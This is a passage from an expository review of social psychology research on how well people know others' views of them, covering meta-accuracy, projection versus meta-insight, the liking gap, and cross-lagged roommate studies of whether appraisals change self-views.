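More than half of the variance in students' guesses about how their partners saw them came from differences between the students guessing. A student who thought one partner found her intelligent tended to think the others did too. The partners agreed with each other much less than she assumed, especially about how much they liked her.

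The students also hardly distinguished between harsh and generous judges. Only about 4 percent of the variance in their guesses depended on whose opinion they were guessing, although the judges did differ in harshness. Kenny and DePaulo suspected that this was because the students were guessing opinions of themselves. Someone may know that a colleague is hard to please and still believe that the colleague thinks well of him. Researchers could test this explanation by also asking people to guess a judge's opinions of others.

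On average, students knew their reputations fairly well but had "just a tiny glimmer of insight" into how one person's view of them differed from another's. Generalized accuracy for traits varied widely, from 0.22 among the job applicants to 0.73 in the discussion groups. The two sets of students who lived together scored 0.57 and 0.59, so they were no more accurate after months of shared living than people who had talked for 20 minutes.

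With a correlation of 0.51, people can also badly misjudge how favorable their reputations are. Kenny (2021), in a summary of his later book, points out that guesses vary more from person to person than reputations do. Given the shares in the table, and assuming that guesses and ratings have the same overall spread, a student who thinks people rate her one point above average has a reputation only about 0.37 points above it. A student who expects to be rated one point below average is also too pessimistic.

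### Which figures are corrected for error

Kenny and DePaulo's best-known figure is the correlation between students' self-views and their generalized perceived appraisals, which averaged 0.87. They corrected it for measurement error, so it estimates the correlation that perfect measures would give. The raw correlations were lower. The correction covered students' guesses about how others saw them in every study, but covered their self-ratings only in the two studies where they rated themselves after each meeting or round of questions.

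The average dyadic accuracy of 0.13 is not corrected for noise, which has probably lowered it. Where Kenny and DePaulo could remove the noise, dyadic accuracy for traits rose from 0.35 to 0.47 in one study and from 0.10 to 0.14 in another. Noise affects generalized accuracy less, because the estimation method already removes much of it from the actor and partner effects. Noise therefore explains some of the gap between generalized accuracy (0.51) and dyadic accuracy (0.13), but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because even the corrected dyadic figures are mostly modest.

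The 0.87 also averages correlations from two different questions. The students who lived together described themselves in general, and their correlations were the lowest, at 0.51 and 0.66. In the interviews and mock dates, students judged themselves in that situation, and the correlations were between 0.96 and 1.00. Asking a student how friendly she has just been, and then how friendly the interviewer found her, is close to asking the same thing twice. A self-concept is closer to a general self-description, so the lower correlations may be the better guide to the looking-glass hypothesis.

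Kenny and DePaulo considered whether the match came from students' habits in using rating scales. If it had, they argued, students' self-ratings should have correlated just as strongly with their ratings of other people, which they made on similar scales. With one exception, those correlations were lower, so a habit of ticking high numbers can't be the whole explanation. Students may still have wanted to appear consistent about themselves, which wouldn't affect how they rated others.

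### The argument that self-views come first

Kenny and DePaulo concluded that the symbolic interactionists had the causal order "exactly wrong, at least for adults". In their account, people work out what others think of them from what they already know or believe about themselves, rather than forming their self-views by working out what others think.

The correlation of 0.87 can't establish this. A correlation that high also makes it harder to tell which of the three quantities (self-views, guesses and real ratings) comes between the other two. If guesses correlated at 0.97 with self-views and at 0.51 with real ratings, Kinch's chain would predict a correlation of 0.49 between self-views and real ratings, and pure projection would predict 0.53. No study of this size could distinguish the two.

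Kenny and DePaulo relied instead on how little the guesses varied. Different partners formed different impressions of the same student. If students had been reading their partners' reactions and drawing conclusions about themselves, their guesses should have differed from one partner to the next, but they barely did. When students rated their partners' traits, they made distinctions that other people agreed with, and they had trouble making such distinctions only when guessing what those partners thought of them.

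The second argument rests on social anxiety, which students had before they met these partners, so the meetings can't have caused it. Socially anxious students tended to think that they had made a poor impression, with a correlation as strong as −0.56 in one study. Their pessimism was partly justified. In the two studies where Kenny and DePaulo could check, others rated anxious students' traits less favorably, with a correlation of −0.32 in each. Someone who always expects to make a poor impression, and usually does, will be right about how others generally see her without observing their reactions.

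Students could also judge correctly who liked them without observing their partners' reactions, by assuming that the people they liked would like them back. On average, how much they liked a partner correlated at 0.56 with how much they thought the partner liked them. Actual liking was much less mutual, with a correlation of 0.21. The assumption therefore made students accurate in groups where liking happened to be mutual, and misled them in other groups.

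These findings are strong evidence against the idea that adults revise their self-views with each new acquaintance, but weaker evidence against Cooley or Mead. A student might have formed her self-view over 15 years from what she supposed her parents, teachers and friends thought of her. She would then arrive at the laboratory with a settled opinion of herself and assume that every stranger she met shared it, so her guesses would look just like those that Kenny and DePaulo collected. Her social anxiety could also be left over from earlier judgments, real or imagined. Kenny and DePaulo similarly suggest that adults may attend little to others' reactions because they attended to them so much as children.

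### Three ways of guessing without feedback

If people don't get their guesses from others' reactions, they must get them from somewhere else. Kenny and DePaulo describe three possible routes.

In the *self-theory* version, people have firm views about their own personalities and assume that their personalities are obvious to everyone. Nadia thinks she is a clear teacher, so she expects Tom to think so too, however today's lesson went.

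In the *self-judgment* version, people observe their own behavior, judge it, and assume that others judge it the same way. Nadia notices that today's lesson went smoothly, decides she was clear, and assumes Tom agrees.

In the *direct observation* version, people infer another person's likely impression of them directly from their own behavior. Nadia knows she rushed the last ten minutes because a fire drill had cut the lesson short. She doesn't think any less of her teaching, but she realizes that Tom, who came in late, may have found her muddled.

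Self-theory alone would explain most of the findings, including the uniform guesses, the high correlation with self-views and the fairly good knowledge of one's reputation. It can't easily explain why people have any dyadic accuracy, because someone who consults only a fixed idea of herself couldn't tell that Omar thinks better of her than Grace does.

The other two versions can explain it, as long as people behave differently with different partners. Nadia, for example, may notice that she is more relaxed around Omar. This should work best when people meet one at a time, since in a group everyone sees the same behavior. Kenny and DePaulo found somewhat higher dyadic accuracy for traits in the one-on-one studies (0.16 to 0.35) than in the discussion groups (0.10). But the other person's face is also easier to read one-on-one, so an explanation based on feedback would predict the same difference.

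A better test is to control how people behave. *ARRMA*, a paper on a later mathematical model of interaction in pairs, describes an experiment in which undergraduates followed a script unrelated to their own dispositions. They could still predict how the other person judged them. A fixed self-theory would have helped them little, because they were not acting like themselves. They must have considered how the scripted behavior would look, or watched how the other person reacted.

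Kenny and DePaulo thought direct observation might be slightly more plausible than the other two versions, mainly because people sometimes expect others to disagree with them. In a 1975 experiment by Robert Wyer and colleagues, women received feedback on their performance in front of an observer. The women expected the feedback to change the observer's opinion of them, but it didn't change their opinion of themselves. Felson found in 1992 that performance affected how people thought others saw them, even when he controlled for their self-views.

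Kenny and DePaulo's main conclusion, that perceived appraisals "follow directly" from self-perceptions, fits the self-judgment version better than the one they thought strongest. In the version they preferred, Nadia goes directly from her behavior to Tom's likely opinion, so her self-view doesn't produce her guess. The two match because she bases both on the same lesson. This still contradicts Kinch's chain, since Tom didn't shape her self-view, but it isn't projection either.

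They said that going further would require measuring how people behaved and varying the feedback that partners gave, which none of the eight studies had done. All the participants were undergraduates, and they rated only positive traits.

### The exceptions Kenny and DePaulo allow

Their conclusion applies to adults in most encounters, and the exceptions limit it considerably. Children may well build their self-concepts partly from what they believe others think of them. Parents may also be more willing than peers or strangers to tell a child something unwelcome, which would give the child better information.

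They expected perceived appraisals to change adults' self-views when the other person is powerful, influential or attractive, or when someone cares a great deal about an attribute but is unsure where they stand on it. They also expected this during transitions, such as starting college or a first job, and later researchers explored that possibility among college roommates. Persistent rejection could also change self-views at any age. Someone who is always picked last for teams will find it hard not to conclude that others think he is inept, and even harder to keep thinking well of himself. Friends who share his good opinion of himself can protect him for a time, but if they come to agree with everyone else, that may be worse for him than the original rejection.

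A trainee teacher whose assessor sits at the back of the room meets several of these conditions because she is new to the work, unsure of her ability, and dependent on the assessor's verdict. Most of the eight studies instead involved short meetings between equals with nothing at stake. Kenny and DePaulo would therefore expect little influence from others in the conditions that produced most of their data.

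### Traits and liking come apart

Kenny and DePaulo had few studies of liking, and most involved strangers. Levesque (1997), in *Meta-Accuracy Among Acquainted Individuals*, applied the same model to 15 groups of four to six people who already knew each other. For personality traits, he again found that people assumed everyone saw them in much the same way, and that they showed generalized accuracy on some traits.

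For liking, however, people thought that some members of their group liked them more than others did, and they could tell which ones with significant dyadic accuracy. Kenny and DePaulo's claim that people think everyone likes them equally therefore did not hold among acquaintances. They had based it mostly on studies of first meetings.

Kenny has since revised the figures in the same direction. In his 2021 summary, the person guessing accounts for about 52 percent of the variance in guesses about traits but only 35 percent in guesses about liking. Relationship effects account for about 12 percent for traits and 38 percent for liking. He reports that dyadic accuracy about liking grows with acquaintance. In 1993 he and DePaulo had speculated that it might not, because friends and couples may stop watching each other once they think they know what to expect.

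However, people can know who likes them without reading anyone's mind. Eisenkraft, Elfenbein and Kopelman (2017), in *We Know Who Likes Us, but Not Who Competes Against Us*, studied the sales staff of a car dealership and students on project teams. People judged well who liked them, and projecting their own feelings helped because liking between colleagues tends to be mutual. Projection failed for competition because people compete against those who outperform them, and a top salesperson may not think much about a colleague who is trying to catch up.

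This contrast is more informative than another accuracy figure because it distinguishes a good method from one that happened to give the right answers. If the sales staff had been reading each other's behavior closely, they should have noticed their rivals too. Kenny favors the same explanation for liking. He acknowledges that other researchers dispute it, but suspects they have underestimated the effect of noise in their measures.

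### Friends from different parts of life

Low dyadic accuracy for traits might also result from the laboratory setting. If Nadia has the same ten-minute conversation with four strangers, she has little reason to behave differently each time or to think that they will see her differently. Carlson and Furr (2009), in *Evidence of Differential Meta-Accuracy*, therefore asked people about their parents, friends from home and friends from college, who see different sides of a person. People could tell how the impressions they made on these groups differed.

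The improvement may be small. Elsaadawy, Carlson and Borkenau (2024), in *Are some people more accurate than others about the unique impressions*, studied 292 American students, each rated by at least three friends, relatives or partners, and 208 German students in groups of four acquaintances. They tested whether people know how others see their whole personality profile, for example whether Maya knows that people see her as more outgoing than punctual. They removed from the profiles what is true of people in general.

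When someone's reputation on a trait was one point further from the norm, their guesses shifted by about 0.6 points in the same direction. When one friend's opinion differed from the others' by a point, the guess about that friend's opinion shifted by only about 0.1 points. Controlling for self-views left a little over half of the first figure, which suggests some meta-insight. These figures are slopes, so they can't be compared directly with the 1993 correlations, but among close friends, as among strangers, people knew their general reputation better than they knew how particular individuals saw them.

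The students also still overestimated how alike their friends' views were. On an index of consistency where 1 is perfect agreement, the views they attributed to their friends scored 0.86 in the American study and 0.79 in the German one, while the friends' real views scored 0.49 and 0.51. This is probably the most secure of Kenny and DePaulo's findings, since it has held across different countries, questionnaires and degrees of closeness.

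### Parents and children

Parents are a favorable case for the looking-glass hypothesis, so they are a harder test of Kenny and DePaulo's view. In *The Looking-Glass Self in Family Context*, Cook and Douglas (1998) collected ratings from 51 families, each with two parents and two children, and analyzed them with the social relations model.

In Cook and Douglas's study, children were not very good at guessing how others saw them. College students' guesses about how their fathers saw them were accurate only for assertiveness. Adolescents showed generalized accuracy on cooperation. Cook and Douglas claimed that their results partly supported a modified version of symbolic interactionist theory.

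With 51 families, a simple test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about four times in ten, so children may know more about their parents' opinions than the significant results suggest. Still, if accuracy in the family were as high as Kinch's theory requires, the study should have found it on more attributes. The weak claim doesn't require that much accuracy.

### A larger role for feedback

In 2012 Erika Carlson and Kenny used the eight studies to test whether people's guesses were too high or too low, which correlations can't show. As Kenny recounts, people somewhat overestimated how favorably others rated their traits, though their self-ratings were much more inflated. They underestimated how much others liked them. Erica Boothby and colleagues also found this underestimation in 2018, both among strangers and among students getting to know their dormitory mates.

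People's guesses about how others see them are evidently less flattering than their views of themselves, so they aren't simply projecting those views onto others. They make some allowance for the possibility that others think less of them than they think of themselves.

Carlson and Kenny's account of how people form their guesses was also broader than Kenny and DePaulo's from 1993. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, a study of burnout and well-being at work, summarizes it in three stages. People consider who they are, then how they behave, and then how others respond to them. The third stage is the use of feedback, which Kenny and DePaulo had thought the least likely explanation.

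Kenny more recently concluded that people do monitor others' reactions, and that this affects their guesses about traits, but that they are not very successful at working out what others actually think. Their accuracy comes from their theories about themselves and from observing their own behavior. This hardly supports the strong claim any more than the 1993 conclusion did, since people still don't learn others' real opinions from their reactions. It is more compatible with the weak claim, because people who misread others' faces could still change how they see themselves based on what they believe they saw.

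### People who know their reputations

In *Examining individual differences in meta-perceptive accuracy using the Social Meta-Accuracy Model*, Hater, Elsaadawy and colleagues (2023) analyzed four samples of people meeting for the first time. Some people knew much better than others how they were generally seen (generalized accuracy), but they hardly differed in how well they knew what a particular stranger thought of them (dyadic accuracy).

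The people with high generalized accuracy were mostly *transparent*, meaning that others saw them as they saw themselves. Kenny and DePaulo's account would predict this, because if everyone assumes that others share their self-view, the people whose self-view others happen to share will be right. This kind of ability would not help people whose self-view is badly mistaken, and they have the most to learn from others.

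Among close friends, Elsaadawy and colleagues did find that people differed in dyadic accuracy, though far less than in generalized accuracy. In the American study, people whose guesses varied more from friend to friend were slightly more accurate about what set each friend's view apart. In the German study, where the friends all knew each other, people whose guesses varied more were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that the Americans knew their friends from different settings, which may have made it easier to notice that they came across differently to each one.

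Accuracy also depends on the trait and on the other person. Tissera and colleagues studied getting-acquainted conversations among 860 people face to face and 911 on Zoom. People were more accurate about traits that are easy to observe and not strongly good or bad, and about the impressions of partners who described themselves as warm. Warm partners may reveal more of what they think, so that people learn from their feedback. They may also be more inclined to see people as those people see themselves, in which case projection alone would explain the greater accuracy.

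### Ninety-three studies, mostly on one occasion

For their systematic review, *How Well Do We Know How Others See Us?* (*Journal of Personality*), Harper and colleagues (2026) screened 1,336 records and kept 93 studies published through 2024. They classified 56 as studies of dyadic accuracy, 17 of generalized accuracy and 20 of both.

Only those 20 can show directly that the same people know their reputations better than they know individuals' opinions of them. Harper and colleagues also found that the two kinds of study differed in their settings and in how well the participants knew each other. Comparing a typical dyadic study with a typical generalized one would therefore confuse differences in the kind of accuracy with differences in the kind of relationship. They recommend standard terms for the two kinds of accuracy, because researchers in different disciplines use different ones.

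Students made up the sample in 60 of the 93 studies, so the people Kenny and DePaulo said might be most open to others' opinions, such as children, are still underrepresented. And 88 of the studies were cross-sectional, so they can't show whether a perceived appraisal comes before or after a change in self-view.

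## Studies that separate insight from projection

People who see themselves accurately and assume others agree will be right about others' opinions without having learned anything from them. To test whether people have insight beyond this projection, researchers look at cases where self-views differ from others' actual opinions. For example, they can compare trainees who rate themselves the same and check whether those whose colleagues rate them higher also guess that they are rated higher.

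A regression answers this for a whole sample:

guess = b₀ + b₁ × actual appraisal + b₂ × self-view + error

The coefficient b₁ is how much higher people guess when others rate them one point higher, among people with the same self-view. Erika Carlson, Simine Vazire and Michael Furr named this *meta-insight* in 2011. b₂ is how much higher people guess when they rate themselves one point higher, among people whom others rate alike. Researchers usually interpret it as projection, but the same coefficient would appear if people had adopted the opinions they attribute to others. The constant b₀ raises or lowers everyone's guesses by the same amount, and the error covers whatever else affects a guess.

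Under pure projection, b₁ is zero. At the invented school Southside, the regression gives a b₁ of zero and a b₂ of 0.80 (in standard deviations), even though trainees' guesses had a respectable correlation of 0.40 with their colleagues' real ratings. At Northside, b₁ is 0.21 and b₂ is 0.71, so trainees there know something about their colleagues' views that they couldn't infer from their self-views.

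Measuring self-views poorly can make people appear to have insight that they lack. If Southside's researchers had measured self-views with a single question whose reliability was 0.64, b₁ would have been 0.17. The regression controls only for the self-views that people reported, so it would not remove the influence on their guesses of whatever the question missed.

### How much insight people have

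According to Mosch and Borkenau (2016), Carlson, Vazire and Furr found that others' impressions predicted people's guesses about how others saw them, even with self-views held constant. Self-views also independently predicted the guesses, so people seemed to be using both projection and insight.

Elsaadawy and colleagues fitted this regression in their study of close acquaintances, and their figures show how large each part can be.

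| Change in a student's guess for each one-point difference in | American students | German students |
|---|---|---|
| reputation, ignoring self-view | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| reputation, holding self-view constant | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| self-view, holding reputation constant | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| one acquaintance's particular opinion, holding self-view constant | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Suppose Maya rates herself equally outgoing and punctual, but her friends rate her one point more outgoing than punctual. By these figures, she will guess that they see a difference of about a third of a point, which is in the right direction but much too small.

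Controlling for self-views hardly changed the last figure, which had been 0.10 and 0.09 without that control. This is expected, because a single fixed self-view doesn't help a person tell one friend's opinion from another's.

People also differ in how much they project. Mosch and Borkenau studied 52 groups of four acquainted German students, apparently the same 208 students as in the table. Students with higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of personality disorder projected more and had less meta-insight. High self-esteem may encourage projection, or noticing that others see them differently may lower people's self-esteem. Students also projected more onto people they had known for longer. This fits poorly with the looking-glass hypothesis, which predicts that people learn most about themselves from those who know them well.

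*Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* reports that insight, like accuracy in general, tends to be stronger for visible traits such as extraversion than for less visible ones such as neuroticism.

### Blind spots

Others may also agree about something that a person neither sees in herself nor expects them to see. In *I still cannot see it*, Gallrein, Weßels and colleagues (2016) looked for such blind spots in two studies.

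The first study included 73 students at a German university. Three kinds of informants rated each student on 107 items: classmates who liked the student, classmates who did not much like the student, and friends or relatives whom the student had chosen. The students rated themselves and guessed how others in general would rate them. The researchers then subtracted from each informant's ratings everything that the student's self-ratings and guesses could predict, along with the pattern that informants typically add when rating anyone. If only private quirks and careless answers had remained, what was left of different informants' ratings would have been unrelated.

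The correlation was 0.23 in the first study and 0.29 in the second, which had 129 American students and 545 informants. Pooling both with an earlier study gave 0.26 across 267 people. Classmates who disliked a student still agreed somewhat with the people that student had chosen (0.16), so it is hard to attribute all the agreement to shared liking or disliking.

This subtraction has the same weakness as the regression. If students reported their self-views and guesses imprecisely, some traits they knew about would remain in the leftovers, making the blind spots look larger than they are. The blind spots also vary a good deal from person to person. For some of the American students the leftovers did not agree at all, and for one the correlation was 0.73.

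The typical blind spot was flattering, in that the pattern informants added for the average student closely followed how desirable the traits were (r = 0.88 in the German study). Their additions for a particular student were neutral on average, so people seem to overlook their distinctive strengths about as often as their distinctive weaknesses.

If a person doesn't suspect that others hold a certain opinion of him, that opinion can't change his self-view in the way Kinch proposed, however many people share it. It may still affect him through the way they treat him.

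### Accuracy of rank order and bias in level

Slopes and correlations don't measure whether people's guesses are too high or too low overall. In *Eagerness and Optimistically Biased Metaperception*, singers predicted the scores that five judges would give them. The predictions averaged 84.59 and the actual scores 83.85, with a correlation of 0.56 between them. The singers had some idea how they would score relative to one another, and as a group they were only slightly too optimistic.

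The best-known bias in level is that people tend to underestimate how much others like them. *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (Boothby et al., 2018) asked pairs of strangers to talk for five minutes and then say, in separate rooms, how much they liked each other and how much they thought the other person liked them. In the first study, with 36 people, liking averaged 5.82 on a seven-point scale and guesses averaged 5.17. Since everyone in a pair both gives and receives a rating, the average liking given must equal the average received, so the guesses were too low by about two-thirds of a point on average.

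The gap was largest among shy people, and the least shy showed no significant gap. It persisted in conversations of up to 45 minutes, although people who talked for longer liked each other more. Before talking, participants at British workshops on talking to strangers expected to find their partners more interesting than their partners would find them. The difference nearly doubled after they had talked.

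Boothby and colleagues argue that people miss visible signs of how much others like them because they are too busy criticizing their own performance. Two research assistants watched videos of the first study's conversations and rated how much each person seemed to like the other. Their ratings predicted how much people liked their partners, but did not significantly predict how much the partners felt liked.

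This evidence is weaker than it first appears. There were only 15 videos. The estimated link between the assistants' ratings and the partners' guesses was positive, and its margin of error included a link as strong as the one between the ratings and real liking. The test also concerned rank order, whereas the liking gap is a bias in level. An assistant can pick out the friendlier of two people without knowing whether either deserves a 5 or a 6. Participants may also have rated strangers generously, in which case their partners' lower guesses were closer to how much they were really liked.

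Self-criticism has more direct support. In a second study, 84 people listed the moments that had shaped their impression of their partner and their partner's impression of them. They thought their partner's impression rested on more negative moments than their own did, and this difference statistically accounted for about a quarter of the liking gap. But asking what someone disliked about you is close to asking how much they liked you, so both answers may reflect the same pessimism.

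Boothby and colleagues also followed 102 first-year students who shared suites in a dormitory. From September to February the students underestimated how much their suite mates liked them, but by May the gap had disappeared. They may have come to know each other better, or deciding whether to live together again may have forced them to say what they thought. In May the researchers offered half the students a chance to win $100 for the most accurate guesses. The offer made no significant difference, but by then there was no gap for it to reduce.

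### Do people overestimate or underestimate how well others think of them?

The findings on liking agree with Carlson and Kenny's earlier finding that people underestimate how much others like them. For traits, Carlson and Kenny found that people slightly overestimate how favorably others see them, which fits a long tradition of research on inflated self-regard.

In 2022 Norhan Elsaadawy and Erika Carlson challenged the result for traits. Their account, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), describes six studies of new acquaintances, friends and relatives. People tended to underestimate how positively others saw them on most traits, including intelligence, honesty and sense of humor. But about a third of participants were accurate and 18 percent overestimated, which leaves roughly half who underestimated.

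Extraversion was the main exception. People who met in small groups underestimated how outgoing they had seemed, while people who met one-on-one overestimated it. Elsaadawy and Carlson suggest that people in groups notice how little they are talking, whereas keeping up a conversation with one person feels like hard work.

The regression shows how both results for traits could be right. If all three quantities are measured from the average actual appraisal, then:

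average bias = b₀ + b₂ × (average self-view − average actual appraisal)

Suppose trainees rate their own clarity at 7 on average, and b₂ is 0.45. Projection raises their guesses by 0.45 if strangers rate them at 6, so they overestimate, and lowers them by the same amount if friends rate them at 8, so they underestimate. The constant b₀ covers any general caution, such as the humility that Elsaadawy and Carlson think people show when they are unsure what impression they have made.

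The two sets of studies do differ in this way. In Carlson and Kenny's data, people's guesses about how others saw them were inflated much less than their self-ratings, as the formula predicts when b₂ is well below 1. Elsaadawy and Carlson report that self-views were more negative than others' views, especially those of friends and family. Participants had nominated these friends and relatives themselves, and Gallrein and colleagues warn that informants chosen this way tend to have extremely positive views of the person who chose them. Parents are even more biased. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who knows you best?*, Vazire has mostly stopped collecting ratings from parents because they all describe their children as brilliant and charming.

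The choice of informants can't explain why people also underestimated new acquaintances' opinions of them in the later studies. The disagreement there depends on whether people generally rate themselves higher or lower than others rate them. The meta-analysis *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* compared self-ratings with others' ratings across 152 samples and 33,033 people, and found almost no average difference. If self-views are too high in some samples and too low in others, projection alone will make people's guesses err in both directions.

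Other studies show that people can err in either direction. In *Meta-Accuracy on the Internet*, people whom strangers judged from selfies and written text overestimated how warm they seemed, but underestimated how competent their writing made them look. Lees, Young and Waytz (2022) found that people who had acted in morally questionable ways were fairly accurate about how others judged them, but still too positive. People don't generally overestimate how much others like them, and whether they overestimate how others rate their traits depends on the trait, the judge and their self-view.

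Bias in level and accuracy about the pattern may also have different consequences. Hasagani Tissera and colleagues studied 214 people at 12 speed-dating events in New Zealand. Participants rated each date on eight attributes, such as kindness and ambition, and guessed how each date had rated them. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Thinking a date likes you makes you like them more* that people who thought a date saw them favorably were more interested in that date, and people who underestimated the date's opinion were less interested. Dates were more interested in people who correctly guessed how that date in particular saw them.

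Despite the article's title, the study can't show that feeling admired causes attraction. Someone who is attracted to a date may hope, and so believe, that the date thinks well of him. An interested date may also give clearer signals, making her opinion easier to guess. Either way, people's beliefs about how others saw them varied with something other than their general self-views.

### What makes people more accurate

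*Self-Observation of Social Behavior and Metaperception* (Albright and Malloy, 1999) reports three experiments, with 68, 72 and 101 participants, on whether people predict others' judgments of them better after seeing themselves from the outside. Albright and Malloy filmed small groups making a decision, and the members then judged how socially anxious each of the others was. Some participants watched the film of their own group and others watched a different group. Those who had watched their own group predicted more accurately how the other members had judged them.

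Albright and Malloy concluded that the film gave people objective information about their own behavior. This supports Kenny and DePaulo's suggestion that people can infer from their own behavior what impression they made, without being told. However, the film also showed the rest of the group, so a participant could have noticed a frown she had missed at the time. She would not have seen that frown in a different group's film. To rule this out, researchers could show people a film in which only they are visible.

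The Association for Psychological Science reports, however, that watching ourselves on videotape does not substantially alter how we see ourselves, although other people watching the same tape readily notice traits we are unaware of. If both findings hold for the same people and traits, a perceived appraisal can become more accurate while the self-view stays the same. That would count against the weak claim, at least in the short term.

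Warm partners' impressions were easier to guess in the getting-acquainted conversations. *Do we really know what others think about us?* (The Varsity, 2020) reports that Elsaadawy, Carlson and Lauren Human also found, in research with more than a thousand participants, that some people's impressions were easier to judge than others'.

### How much others' views could add to a self-view

By a rough estimate from Gallrein and colleagues' figures, students' self-views in the German study accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in an informant's ratings across traits. The students' guesses about how others saw them accounted for about 6 percent more. In the American study, the figures were 34 and 5 percent. Even these small additions may overstate the students' insight, because they include knowledge of how people tend to describe anyone, and because imprecise self-ratings make insight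 look larger.

Most of this extra knowledge is about a person's general reputation, so it could support influence from Mead's generalized other much better than influence from one person with an unusual opinion.

*The Validity of Meta-Perceptions as a Measure of Personality* (Carlson, 2013) compared how well self-views and perceived appraisals predicted test scores, everyday behavior, reputation and life events in five samples. The two measures did about equally well for most traits and outcomes. Perceived appraisals had their clearest advantage in predicting everyday behavior and what people were known for doing, and on extraversion and attractiveness. People could therefore sometimes make their self-views more accurate by adjusting them toward what they think others see.

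Meta-insight misses some of what people have learned from others, though, because it excludes anything already reflected in their self-views. If Nadia realizes that her colleagues find her muddled but still considers herself clear, she has meta-insight. If she comes to agree with them over the next term, her self-view will predict their opinion as well as her guess does, and her meta-insight will disappear.

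## Panel studies of whether appraisals change self-views

To tell whether Nadia is coming to share her colleagues' opinion of her, researchers need a panel study, which questions the same people more than once. They have used such studies to compare how much other people's opinions influence later self-views with how much self-views influence other people's later opinions.

### The cross-lagged design

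Suppose many trainees rate their own clarity in September and again in December, and one colleague of each trainee rates them on both dates. Two regressions describe what happened in between:

self-view in December = a + b × self-view in September + c × actual appraisal in September + error

actual appraisal in December = d + e × actual appraisal in September + f × self-view in September + error

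In the first equation, b measures how stable self-views are, and c measures the *appraisal effect*. Among trainees who rated themselves the same in September, c is how much higher they rate themselves in December for each extra point their colleague gave them in September. In the second equation, f measures the *self-verification effect*, which is how far the colleague's opinion later moves toward the trainee's September self-view. The design is called cross-lagged because the paths for these two effects run from an earlier date to a later one and cross in a diagram.

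If every rating is in standard deviations, the appraisal effect depends on just three correlations:

c = [r(actual₁, self₂) − r(self₁, self₂) × r(self₁, actual₁)] / [1 − r(self₁, actual₁)²]

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for September and December. The product in the numerator removes a correlation that would appear even if nobody influenced anybody. Tom's September rating will predict Nadia's December self-view to some extent because it already agreed with her self-view in September and her self-view has lasted.

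The design rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, since Nadia's self-view in December can't have caused Tom's rating in September. It also makes the results harder to explain by a shared cause. McNulty and Swann (1994) point out in *Identity Negotiation in Roommate Relationships* that such a cause would have to be related both to the first appraisal and to the part of the later self-view that the earlier self-view doesn't predict.

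Such factors are plausible, though. The psychologist Lee Jussim suggested one in 1991. Tom may see in September that Nadia's lessons are muddled, and she may discover it when her pupils do badly in November. Her self-view then moves toward his opinion, even though his opinion had no effect on her. Stets and Burke summarize another possibility, from Felson's work, in *A Sociological Approach to Self and Identity*. People learn a group's standards and apply them to themselves, while the group's members judge them by the same standards. A trainee who spends the autumn learning what her school counts as clear teaching could come to agree with Tom even if she never thinks about what he thinks of her.

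What a panel study can detect also depends on the time between its two measurements. Stets and Burke distinguish a person's more lasting self-views from a "working copy" that changes with the situation. After three months, a remark that depressed Nadia for an evening will have left no trace, and an influence that takes ten years to build up will have barely begun.

### Two studies of college roommates

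Roommates suit this design because a university can assign two strangers to the same room, and a researcher can question both before they know each other well. In 1955 the psychologist Melvin Manis found that roommates' appraisals influenced students' later self-concepts, but only when the roommate's view of the student was more favorable than the student's own. McNulty and Swann suspected that getting on well together, rather than the appraisals themselves, might have caused this effect.

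McNulty and Swann ran two studies of their own at the University of Texas. The first, in the autumn of 1990, followed 69 same-sex pairs of roommates who had not lived together before. The students filled in questionnaires in the second and twelfth weeks of class. They rated themselves and their roommate on four abilities and five broad personality traits, using ten-point scales that compared them with other students of their age. They also completed a standard self-esteem questionnaire and a version of it about their roommate, which the researchers called global worth. The researchers asked roommates not to discuss their answers. In the analyses, one roommate in each pair was the person rated and the other was the judge.

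A year later, the second study followed 95 new pairs over the same ten weeks. It dropped the personality traits to make room for questions about perceived appraisals. The table gives the standardized coefficients from both studies. An asterisk marks those statistically significant in the expected direction.

| Attribute | Study 1: appraisal effect | Study 1: self-verification effect | Study 2: appraisal effect | Study 2: self-verification effect |
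|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic ability | 0.00 | 0.37* | 0.18* | 0.15* |
| Social skills | 0.16* | 0.28* | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| Athletic ability | 0.16* | 0.30* | −0.04 | 0.20* |
| Attractiveness | 0.13 | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Global worth | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Emotional stability | −0.07 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Extraversion | 0.14* | 0.25* | – | – |
| Openness | 0.19* | 0.09 | – | – |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | −0.09 | – | – |
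| Conscientiousness | 0.23* | 0.01 | – | – |

In Study 1, appraisals predicted later self-views on five of the ten attributes, but the effects were small. Of two students who gave themselves the same score for social skills in week 2, the one whose roommate had rated them a point higher would rate themselves about 0.16 points higher in week 12. Appraisals explained a further 2 to 5 percent of the variance in later self-views, beyond what earlier self-views explained.

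Nearly all the tests were one-tailed, which means that only effects in the predicted direction could count as significant, but weaker evidence was enough. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the appraisal effects for social skills and extraversion would not have been significant in the usual two-tailed test, and the other three would have been narrowly significant. Still, if appraisals had no influence, about one test in twenty should have been significant by chance, and five of the ten were.

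McNulty and Swann could check Jussim's objection. They had collected the students' SAT (American college admissions test) scores and high school sports records, and five judges had rated each student's social skills and looks from a videotaped interview. All the effects on abilities remained when McNulty and Swann controlled for these measures.

The check is better for some abilities than for others. Sports records correlated at 0.49 with how athletic students thought they were, and SAT scores at 0.35 with how academically able they thought they were. But the judges' ratings of social skills correlated at −0.16 with the students' own ratings and −0.07 with their roommates', so the judges, who relied on a short interview, were rating something different from what the roommates were rating. Controlling for the judges' ratings could do little to remove the influence of real social skills. McNulty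 and Swann found three of their five effects on personality traits, and they did not try to measure students' actual standing on those traits.

Noise in the self-ratings can also inflate the appraisal effect, just as it inflates estimates of meta-insight. The inflation is greatest for traits on which roommates agreed from the start, such as athletic ability, where the correlation was 0.54. If the reliability of the first self-ratings was 0.85, the true appraisal effect would be only about 0.07 for athletic ability and 0.12 for social skills. The effects for openness and conscientiousness would hardly change, because roommates had barely agreed about those traits in week 2. These two effects are therefore the study's most convincing results, though nobody measured whether the roommates were simply right.

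### Which effects appeared twice

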